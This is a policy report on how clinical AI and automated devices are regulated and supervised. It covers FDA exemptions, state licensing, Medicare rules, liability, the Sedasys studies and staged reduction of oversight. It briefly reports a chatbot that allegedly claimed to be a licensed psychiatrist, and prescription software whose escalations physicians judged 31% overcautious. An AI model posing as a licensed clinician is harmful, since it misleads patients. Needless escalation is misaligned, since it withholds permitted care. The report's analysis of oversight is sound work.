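Some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device, must display or analyse medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

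Software that reads eye photographs is therefore always a device. A program that uses a patient's kidney results to suggest a lower drug dose, and shows the guideline behind the suggestion, could be exempt because a physician can check the reasoning herself.

A physician can independently review the basis for software's recommendation only if she has time. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, still treats urgency as a reason to regulate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used to consider urgency when asking whether software supports a professional's decision, and now considers it when asking whether the professional can review the basis independently. The approach is otherwise the same. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS)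 Guidance Update* notes that software predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, for example, is still a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also weigh how automated the software is.

Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. For its own assessment, a hospital could reasonably use the time test described earlier and treat a decision as time-critical if a physician couldn't check the software's reasoning and still act in time to prevent harm.

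The legal test is whether a clinician can review the software's reasoning, even if she usually doesn't. Exempt software may need more supervision than other software, because the FDA hasn't checked its accuracy and the clinician is the main safeguard. A hospital that stops having clinicians review the recommendations undermines the reason for the exemption. Software that gives advice straight to patients doesn't qualify, because the exemption covers only support for professionals.

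### Why clearance doesn't settle who may practise

FDA clearance of a medical device doesn't give anyone the right to practice medicine. The federal government has traditionally regulated medical technology, while states have regulated medical professionals, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. Software that diagnoses or prescribes falls under both federal and state regulation.

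In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and offered assessments. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls this the first action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. The company replies that its characters are fictional. Holland & Knight advises that a tool's function often matters more than its label, so a tool that asks about symptoms and returns a diagnosis is at greater legal risk than one that books appointments.

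California's law AB 1979 goes further. According to Holland & Knight, it requires licensed providers to use independent professional judgment when AI informs care, and bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which required hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to preserve that judgment. A Californian clinic with an autonomous eye camera needs legal advice on whether grading a photograph is a licensed function, because federal authorisation of the camera doesn't settle this.

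Other states may answer differently. States had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). A bill in Iowa would have licensed companies to provide fully autonomous AI care. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) quotes a physicians' lobbyist who wanted a trained human as a "safety check", while the bill's supporters said it would help places with too few doctors. The bill didn't pass, but the Cicero Institute, which wrote the model bill it was based on, published a new version of the model in September. If a state took longer than 90 days to decide on a licence, the new version would let the company automatically get a two-year provisional one on its own sworn statement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

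### Whether AI can prescribe under federal law

In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, law professor Sara Gerke separates two federal questions: whether prescribing software is a device that needs FDA review, and whether software can prescribe at all. The second arises because the statute requires authorisation by a "practitioner licensed by law", which she reads as meaning a human.

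Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states control. This argument has some force, because states do decide whom to license. But Utah's agreements only suspend the enforcement of certain state rules. As Holland & Knight notes, they don't license the AI, waive federal law, protect anyone from malpractice claims or change the standard of care, so it's hard to argue that the software is "licensed by law" in Utah. The question will become urgent if the software starts sending renewals to pharmacies on its own. In early November, according to Tanner, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic renewal.

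The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the product. Modern Action lists the bill's last recorded step as referral to a House committee. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, infers from the bill that current law is at best unsettled. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a separate draft, the PATIENT AI Act, for comment until 1 December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes the draft as covering how federal agencies review and pay for AI products. The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws, according to Baker Donelson's *Federal AI Framework and Trump America AI Act*. A clinic shouldn't plan around any of these proposals until Congress passes them.

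### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over, sets a supervision level for each diagnostic service it covers for hospital outpatients. eCFR's *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients* defines these levels as of June 2026.

| Medicare's term | What the physician must do | Nearest supervision level in this reference |
|---|---|---|
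| General | Keep overall direction and control, without being present | Remote, reviewing afterwards or absent |
| Direct | Be immediately available to help throughout | Immediately available, or remote with live video |
| Personal | Be in the room | In the room |

Direct supervision is the middle level, despite its name. The physician can be far from the building, because Medicare now accepts live video. Medicare does not accept audio alone, or video for operations whose fee includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care. Venable (2026) reports that the change is permanent and applies to most services that need direct supervision, and that the physician must be able to see and hear the service and intervene at once.

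A physician supervising by video can meet Medicare's payment rule but can't lift a patient's jaw to open the airway. The hospital therefore has to apply the time test separately, and may need to pay for someone on site even if Medicare doesn't require it.

Under a separate rule for anaesthesia, Medicare pays a physician to direct up to four anaesthetics at once if she meets certain conditions, which FindLaw reproduces and *7 Rules for Medical Direction of Nurse Anesthetists* (Becker's ASC Review) summarises. For every patient, she must examine them beforehand, prescribe the anaesthetic plan and personally take part in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them where these apply. She must check on the patient frequently and make sure that a qualified person does whatever she doesn't do herself. She must also stay physically available for emergencies and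 provide any care needed after the anaesthetic. With a few exceptions, she can't do other work at the same time.

According to Becker's ASC Review, a physician is paid half as much for directing a case as for doing it alone. If each case is worth $400, directing two brings in $400 and directing four brings in $800, so she earns more at the ratio that the largest staffing study linked to more complications. The payment rule doesn't allow a closed-loop pump to replace the nurse anaesthetist, because a pump is presumably not a qualified person. A hospital that tried this could lose the payment even if the pump performed well.

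Payment can also discourage physician involvement. Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging with an autonomous analysis and report. Medicare pays for it without a physician's interpretation, so a clinic that had a specialist review every image would have to pay for the specialist's time another way.

### Writing the local policy

A hospital can be stricter than the law, and often should be, because none of these rules sets a catch rate. The AMA's nonbinding October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions offers an outline. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that it covers what the AI does, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the result.

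The policy should give names and times, because "A physician supervises the software" could describe almost anything. If the policy says "Dr Patel rereads 80 cleared photographs every Friday and can suspend the camera", others can check whether this is true, and she can say whether she has time. A hospital shouldn't promise more than its staff do, because a patient's lawyer may use the broken promise as evidence of negligence.

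### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

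Neither article requires a physician, a person in the room or approval of each result. Oversight measures should fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so autonomous eye screening could comply if trained staff monitored it and could stop it. The reference to automation bias is welcome, but knowing about the bias may not do much to prevent it. In the ChatGPT trial described earlier, bad advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output.

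The EU AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale and the device either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. This covers most diagnostic software. A pump that runs on fixed rules written by engineers may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, even though it can kill a patient faster than diagnostic software can.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements, so hospitals should check again nearer the date. The EU's medical device regulation already requires makers to reduce the risks of error in use.

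### One missed diagnosis under three arrangements

Suppose a 61-year-old woman with diabetes has her eyes photographed at a hospital clinic. The software clears her. Eight months later, fragile new vessels bleed and she loses the sight of one eye. An expert can see the vessels in the original photograph.

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a patient who lost her sight after a missed diagnosis generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they fell below a reasonable standard, and that better care would probably have saved her sight. Some states relax the last requirement. A missed diagnosis alone isn't enough, since careful specialists miss disease too. A claim against the device's maker can rest instead on a product defect or a missing warning.

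| Arrangement | Possible claim against the clinician | Against the hospital | Against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician signs every result | She missed what a competent reader would have seen, or signed without looking | It employs her, or gave her too little time for each photograph | The software was defective, or the maker overstated its accuracy |
| Physician reviews a 10% sample | She reviewed this photograph badly, or ignored signs that the software was failing | It chose too small a sample, or did nothing about earlier errors | The same, or it failed to disclose a known weakness |
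| Machine reports alone | The doctor who ordered the test ignored symptoms that called for an eye specialist | It used the camera on the wrong patients, or told them that their eyes were healthy | The same, with no reading physician to share the blame |

A physician who signs every result is the easiest person to sue. Her name is on the photograph in the record, and the system may have logged that she had it open for four seconds. Holland & Knight warns that review may give little protection if it is nominal, delayed or unable to change the recommendation.

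With a 10% sample, the physician would probably never have seen this photograph. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, she would reread about 83 of the 832 cleared photographs and come across one or two of the 13 misses. It would be hard to blame her for the others, so the patient's lawyer would ask who chose 10% and why. If the hospital chose it to save money, without working out how many misses it would leave, that could be the strongest part of the patient's case.

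When a device reports results without a physician, most of the attention shifts to the liability of the maker and the hospital. Michael Abràmoff, who founded IDx, has argued that companies selling autonomous diagnosis should accept liability for its errors. But a patient may find a maker harder to sue than a doctor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding process, which Sedasys went through, blocks many state-law claims about a device's design. Makers of devices that the FDA clears by an easier route have less protection. American courts also disagree on when software counts as a product. In the EU, a directive covering products sold from 9 December 2026 settles this by counting software as a product.

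There is no settled formula for dividing liability. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the European region had liability standards for AI errors. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AMA has suggested dividing responsibility by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent the harm. That would be fair to the physician who never saw the photograph, but courts don't have to follow it. The hospital's contract with the maker should specify who pays for which kinds of error, and the hospital should tell its malpractice insurer before it reduces review.

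### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

A physician who signs results may disagree with the machine. To test how the public would judge her, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which AI advised a physician on treatment and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either followed or rejected the advice. People judged her most favourably when she followed advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give unusual care didn't give her the same protection.

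Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found it, 50.0% when the AI had also missed it, and 56.3% when the story included no AI. For the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found it and 63.5% when the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist, especially about the bleed.

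The participants read short stories alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages therefore can't predict verdicts, but their direction is plausible because a physician's miss looks worse when a machine found the disease.

This could discourage the part of review that works best. In the mammogram study described earlier, second readers cleared about 15 false alarms for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. The women spared unnecessary tests have no reason to sue, so a court would hear only about the dismissed cancers. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may recall everyone the machine flags, leaving the hospital to pay for a review that changes little. A brief written reason for each dismissal and a record of how often the software raises false alarms may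 help her defence.

In November the AMA adopted a policy of seeking laws that protect physicians who decline an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. California's governor had just vetoed a narrower measure, AB 2575. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, it would have stopped hospitals from punishing care workers who overrode decision-support software, even if a patient was harmed. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes a version that also protected workers who relied on the software but kept their duty to meet the standard of care. That balance seems sensible, because unconditional protection would also cover a physician who overrode a correct warning without looking at it.

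### The supervisor who takes the blame

Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Elish suggests that the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, though automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

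Automated medical devices could easily expose clinicians to lawsuits over decisions they didn't make or barely checked. HealthDay reports that in Utah's acne pilot, each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Similarly, a physician who must sign 300 normal X-rays an hour has 12 seconds for each. Her signature adds little safety, but it allows a patient's lawyer to name her in a lawsuit.

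The counterargument is that patients need an individual who is accountable. Nonalgorithmic points out that a state can examine and discipline a licensed physician and ask her to explain a choice, whereas it can only fine a company or revoke its licence. A named person also has a reason to complain when the software starts to fail, because her career is at risk. Under the Cicero Institute's model law, a company's medical director would carry no automatic professional liability for the AI's output. This would spare her unfair blame but could leave patients with no individual who has to explain what went wrong.

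Elish objects to naming a person as responsible only when that person lacks the time, information or power to change the result. A hospital can avoid this by making each person responsible only for what she controls. In the case of the woman who lost her sight, the reviewing physician would be responsible for the 83 photographs she reread and for reporting any pattern of errors, and the medical director for deciding that 83 were enough.

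## Testing whether supervision can be reduced

A medical director who thinks 83 rereadings are enough, or wants to cut them to 40, needs evidence about errors too rare to notice in daily work. The FDA had the same problem when it approved Sedasys, a machine that administers propofol. Hospitals could use it only with an anaesthesia professional on site. The FDA ordered two studies and specified in advance which results would keep that restriction in place.

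### The two studies the FDA ordered for Sedasys

The first study tested how bedside staff responded to alarms. Ethicon planned to enrol 866 patients, or about 840 after dropouts, and record the staff's response whenever a patient's oxygen saturation fell to 92% (a yellow alarm) or 85% (a red alarm). Staff were supposed to check the patient urgently after a yellow alarm and give suitable treatment after a red one. The FDA expected them to respond to every alarm, and the restriction would stay if a committee confirmed even one failure to respond.

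The more alarms sounded, the harder this test was to pass. In the main trial, 35 of the 496 Sedasys patients (7%) had oxygen saturation below 90% for more than 15 seconds. At that rate, about 60 of the 840 patients would set off a yellow alarm, and probably more, because the yellow alarm sounds at 92%. A team that responds to 99% of alarms would have a 55% chance of responding to all 60, but only a 13% chance of responding to all of them if there were 200, so a good team could easily fail. Yet a perfect record on 60 alarms would still be consistent with staff who ignore 1 in 20. Someone also had to document each response as it happened, so staff presumably knew their responses were being recorded and may have been unusually alert.

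In the second study, of 7,430 patients in routine practice, Ethicon would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to treat an over-sedated patient's airway by hand because the gastroenterologist's team couldn't manage it. The study would fail if this happened twice, or if it happened once and an investigation found the training programme at fault.

The FDA wanted 99% confidence that such rescues happened in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no rescues in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit, the highest rate still plausible when no rescues are seen.

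| Rescues in 7,430 patients | Upper limit per 1,000 (one-sided, 99%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.89 | Pass, unless the training was to blame |
| 2 | 1.13 | Fail |

Machines much safer than the limit could still fail the test. The next table assumes that the training programme would not cause any rescues.

| True rescue rate | Rescues expected | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
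| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.7 | 11% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 83% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.4 | 95% |

A machine that needed rescues at half the permitted rate, 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, would still fail about nine times in ten, because 7,430 patients produce too few rescues to distinguish the two rates. If the study instead included 32,000 patients and allowed up to 19 rescues, the machine would pass about 81% of the time and patients would be equally well protected, but the study would need more than four times as many patients.

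Passing would not have shown whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An endoscopy unit that does 20 colonoscopies a day treats about 5,000 patients a year. Even after a clean study, up to three of them might need a rescue that nobody on site could provide.

The alarm study would have shown whether staff respond to alarms, but not whether the alarms miss patients in trouble. The rescue study would have included patients the alarms missed. However, a team may call for help sooner when an anaesthetist is nearby, so the study might have counted rescues that the team could have managed alone. An anaesthetist was to stay on site throughout both studies, so neither could directly show what happens without one.

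### What became of the studies

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* lists the first study as terminated, with 51 patients at one site. At the main trial's rate, only three or four would have had low oxygen. If four alarms sounded and staff answered all four, their true failure rate could still be as high as 53% (with 95% confidence).

FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists the second study as terminated too. It gives no enrolment figure, result or reason for termination for either study. Both probably ended because Ethicon left the business in March 2016.

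The 8,000 procedures at Virginia Mason were more than the second study needed, but routine use can replace such a study only if someone counts every rescue, using a definition fixed beforehand. It therefore remains unclear whether Sedasys needed an anaesthesia professional on site.

### How little 250 correct prescriptions prove

Suppose physicians in Utah's renewal pilot find no serious errors in the first 250 prescriptions for a group of medicines. The rule of three, an approximation, puts the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate at three divided by the number of cases, which here is 1.2%. The software could therefore still be making as many as 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals.

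A run of 250 renewals would almost certainly expose an error that affects 1 in 50. But if the error affects 1 in 500, there is a 61% chance that all 250 will be correct.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The pilot's second phase is therefore important. If physicians reviewed another 1,000 prescriptions in the same group and again found no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.24%.

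Even these figures can make the software look safer than it is, because most renewals are easy. Suppose that only 5 of 250 patients on a blood thinner have a reason to stop it, such as a bleeding ulcer. The software then has only five chances to make the most serious mistake, which is renewing the drug for a patient who should stop taking it. Even if it gets all five right, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. A hospital should count the dangerous cases separately and add test cases if there are too few.

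### Reducing supervision in stages

Ethicon tested Sedasys in stages before its main trial. An anaesthesiologist first operated the machine for 48 patients, then watched while a physician and nurse operated it for another 48. After that, the FDA allowed the main trial to run without an anaesthesiologist present. Even if none of the second 48 patients had needed a rescue, the true rescue rate could have been as high as 6%. This evidence was a reasonable basis for a closely monitored trial, but it was much too weak to support general use.

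A hospital can follow a similar sequence. Suppose a health system handles 2,000 renewals of blood-pressure tablets a month and wants software to take them over. It first defines a serious error, such as a renewal that could injure the patient before her next check, and decides that fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals may contain one. The numbers below are for this example, and a pump would need different ones.

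| Stage | Main measure | Move on when | Stop, or restore supervision, when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Serious errors in decisions that nobody acts on | At most one in 4,750 requests | A second serious error occurs: correct the software and restart the count |
| Review before action | Physicians' catch rate on planted errors | They catch at least 90 of 100 and the software still meets the error limit | A serious error reaches a patient: return to silent running |
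| Review afterwards, within a week | Serious errors found, and how quickly staff reach the patient | At most one in another 4,750 renewals, and staff reach 19 of 20 patients within two days in a drill | A patient is injured or a recall comes too late: review before action again |
| Sampled audit | Serious errors in a random 10%, plus every high-risk patient | Six months with no serious error | The audit finds a serious error: review every renewal for that drug until staff find the cause |
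| Wider release | The same errors, counted by site and patient group, plus hospital admissions | No end point; monitoring continues | A site or group exceeds the limit: review before action there |

In silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, the software makes a decision on each real request but keeps it hidden from the clinicians, so their decisions are independent of the software's. A second physician can settle disagreements and should also check some cases in which the software and the clinicians agreed, since both may be wrong. The hospital must commit to the 4,750 cases in advance, because if it stops whenever the results look good, the software will seem safer than it is.

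Silent running is less informative for a closed-loop pump. The controller can calculate a dose every few seconds, but the patient responds to the anaesthetist's dose, so the test can't reveal errors that build up as the pump reacts to the effects of its own doses. Engineers can look for these errors on a simulated patient, but an anaesthetist has to be in the room when the pump first controls a real patient's dose.

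The third stage works only if staff can undo the error. If a reviewer discovers on Friday that Monday's renewal was dangerous, she still has to reach the patient before the patient is hurt. The drill uses harmless calls to test whether staff can reach patients, because a wrong telephone number could prevent the warning from getting through.

Sampling saves the most work but delays the discovery of errors the most. If reviewers check a random 10% of cases and recognise every error they see, about ten errors will occur for each one they find, on average. If they recognise only half, about 20 will. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, the health system would have two serious errors a month, and a perfect reviewer would have only an 18% chance of seeing one in a given month. Also reviewing every high-risk patient, such as those over 80 or with failing kidneys, protects the people most likely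 to be hurt. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal problems among patients nobody expected to be at risk.

Restoring full supervision would take a physician about 67 hours a month, at two minutes for each of the 2,000 renewals. If the hospital has given those hours to other work, it can't return to full review when an alarm sounds. It must either have named physicians in reserve or pause the software and handle the requests as it did before.

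### When supervisors rarely intervene

Suppose physicians stop two renewals in every 1,000. That record fits two very different situations.

| Per 1,000 renewals | Safe software, alert physician | Unsafe software, inattentive physician |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 2 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Interventions | 2 | 2 |
| Errors that reach patients | 0 | 18 |

If the hospital removes the physician, two more errors per 1,000 reach patients in either situation. So even if a manager is right that removing her adds few errors, the software may still not be safe enough to run alone.

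Planted errors can help show whether physicians rarely intervene because the software rarely errs or because they miss its errors. The hospital could add 100 fictitious requests over two months, each with a serious mistake in the software's summary, and block them from going to a pharmacy. If the physicians catch 90, their true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, and their low number of interventions is good evidence that the software rarely errs. If they catch 50, they probably miss about half of the errors, so two interventions per 1,000 requests suggest about four errors, two of which got through.

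If the physicians catch only ten of the planted errors, the hospital should fix the review process before drawing any conclusion about the software. The physicians may have too little time for each case, or the facts they need may be hard to find on the screen. The planted errors should be modeled on mistakes the software has made, since obvious errors would make the physicians look better at catching mistakes than they are. To check the estimate, a second physician can review some real cases without seeing the first decision.

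For a drug pump, simulated faults and unannounced drills have to take the place of planted errors.

### Updates and drift

A good record can become out of date when someone updates the software, or through drift, when the same software performs differently because the patients, equipment or medical practice have changed. For example, if local doctors start using a new drug that interacts with blood-pressure tablets, prescription-renewal software that doesn't check for it will become more dangerous.

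Different checks detect these changes. Innolitics proposed rerunning a device's tests every night to catch a cloud company that changes the underlying AI model without notice. This is a good way to detect an update, because the same questions produce different answers. The tests won't detect the new drug if none of the stored patients takes it, so clinicians have to keep reviewing current cases. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require makers to verify a device again after a design change, but drift can occur without one.

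Software that changed monthly would never get through the 4,750 requests if every update restarted the count, because they take more than two months to arrive. But if the count never restarted, the hospital would be relying on the record of software it no longer used. A practical compromise is to run the old and new versions on the last 5,000 requests and have a physician examine only the cases where they disagree. She can review 50 such cases in an afternoon. Stored requests can't fully test a chatbot, because a new version may ask different questions and so get different answers. A new version of a chatbot therefore needs another period of silent running, or tests with actors who play patients.

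The FDA can already approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, so the maker does not need to submit a new application for each one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a range of options for changes to generative AI devices, from a record in the maker's own files to FDA authorisation before release.

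Some updates widen what the software may do. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom TechTarget cites, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original product received. The company behind Utah's software might be tempted to loosen its limits, because physicians thought 31% of its escalations were overcautious. If it did, the software would start renewing prescriptions for patients it used to pass to a physician. Its 91% agreement rate doesn't measure how well it handles these patients. Until it has a track record with them, physicians should review their renewals before they are issued.

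Agreement rates also miss harm that develops slowly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look reasonable to a reviewer while the patient's blood pressure remained too high. So the hospital should also track these patients' blood pressure and admissions, and compare the results with those of similar patients whose doctors handle renewals.

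### Small groups of patients

Suppose the software makes no serious errors in 4,750 requests, and 95 of these (2%) come from people with severe kidney disease. The upper limit on the serious error rate for that group is about 3%, some 50 times the limit for all requests. The hospital therefore has very little evidence that the software is safe for these people, although it may be.

Small groups are hard to test because they produce few requests, but for the same reason, supervising them takes little physician time. At 2,000 requests a month, about 40 would come from this group, and a physician could review them all in 80 minutes. The hospital could let the software handle everyone else and keep prior review for this group until the record is long enough.

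Hospitals can also combine their records. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's experiment, which could produce evidence faster than a single company's patients would. But a combined average can obscure poor results at individual sites. In the main Sedasys trial, the average oxygen shortfall during colonoscopy with the machine was 17.8 second-percent. Six of the eight sites averaged less than 3, while the other two, which did worst in both groups, averaged 50 and 85.

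The alarm study excluded the same high-risk patients as the main trial, so even a perfect result would not have justified removing the anaesthesia professional from their care.

### Examining machines like clinicians

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests testing generative AI devices partly the way physicians are tested. According to Innolitics, a device would first undergo standard tests of up to ten abilities, chosen to suit its purpose. These abilities include recognising an emergency, indicating uncertainty, adjusting doses for patients with weak kidneys and giving consistent answers when a patient rephrases a question. Other tests would compare its performance across accents, dialects and levels of literacy.

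The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The options range from stored patient cases to a prospective study, which not every device would need. Silent running, trained actors and clinicians' judgments of real cases fall in between.

An exam can test rare dangers much faster than silent running can. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a heart attack, silent running would need about 500,000 conversations to include 500 such cases, while an exam can present 500 in an afternoon. A shared exam would also let a hospital compare products directly, which is difficult when each maker designs its own test.

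But passing an exam is less informative about software than about a physician. Someone who can adjust a dose for failing kidneys can almost certainly also read the date on a prescription, but software that adjusts the dose perfectly may still misread the date. New doctors also spend years in supervised practice, so medicine doesn't rely on exams alone. And if test questions are public, they may have been in the model's training data, a problem the FDA paper acknowledges.

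Someone must also set the pass mark. The FDA mentions using the agreed view of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician". Digital Health Insights notes that it isn't clear how an average-clinician standard would fit with liability for harm. That standard may also be too low for software, because a careless physician affects only her own patients, while one fault in a widely used program can affect everyone with the same condition. Lenz notes that the paper doesn't explain how makers should derive their acceptance criteria, and that the FDA is still asking how many cases a study needs.

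The paper also allows a language model to grade the answers, provided it is independent of the maker and the model's developer. If such a judge were right 95% of the time and checked 10,000 cases containing ten serious errors, it would flag nine or ten of the errors and about 500 correct cases. Its count of errors would be useless, but physicians could find most of the errors by reading about 510 cases instead of 10,000. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the device, however, it may flag none of the ten.

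### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which lobbied for this, argues that a study before release tests one version in one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The numbers support part of this argument, since few companies could run a study of 30,000 patients before release, but a widely used device may reach that many in months.

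The main objection is that patients bear the risk while evidence is gathered, and enough evidence may never be gathered. Manufacturers would be responsible for most of the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, and they have less incentive to look hard for faults once the product is selling. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". The American Hospital Association agrees that some risks emerge only after release, but sees gaps in current monitoring, according to 24x7. Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

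Whether the trade is reasonable depends on how quickly errors do harm and on what happens if the monitoring stops. Weekly review can catch a wrong acne cream before it does lasting damage. With a pump that can stop a patient's breathing, monitoring would often detect a fault only after patients had been injured.

Sedasys is a useful precedent because the FDA approved it with important questions unanswered but required an anaesthesia professional to stay on site until studies answered them. Both studies ended early because the device failed commercially, but patients still had that protection. If the FDA had let the professional leave before the studies were finished, patients would have been without one, and without the evidence the studies were meant to provide.

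The Sedasys restriction also held back sales, which probably made it harder to collect the evidence that could have justified lifting it. A regulator could ease this problem by letting a few well-monitored clinics work without the professional on site once the early results are good, on condition that the professional returns if the maker misses a reporting date. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to impose monitoring requirements like these.
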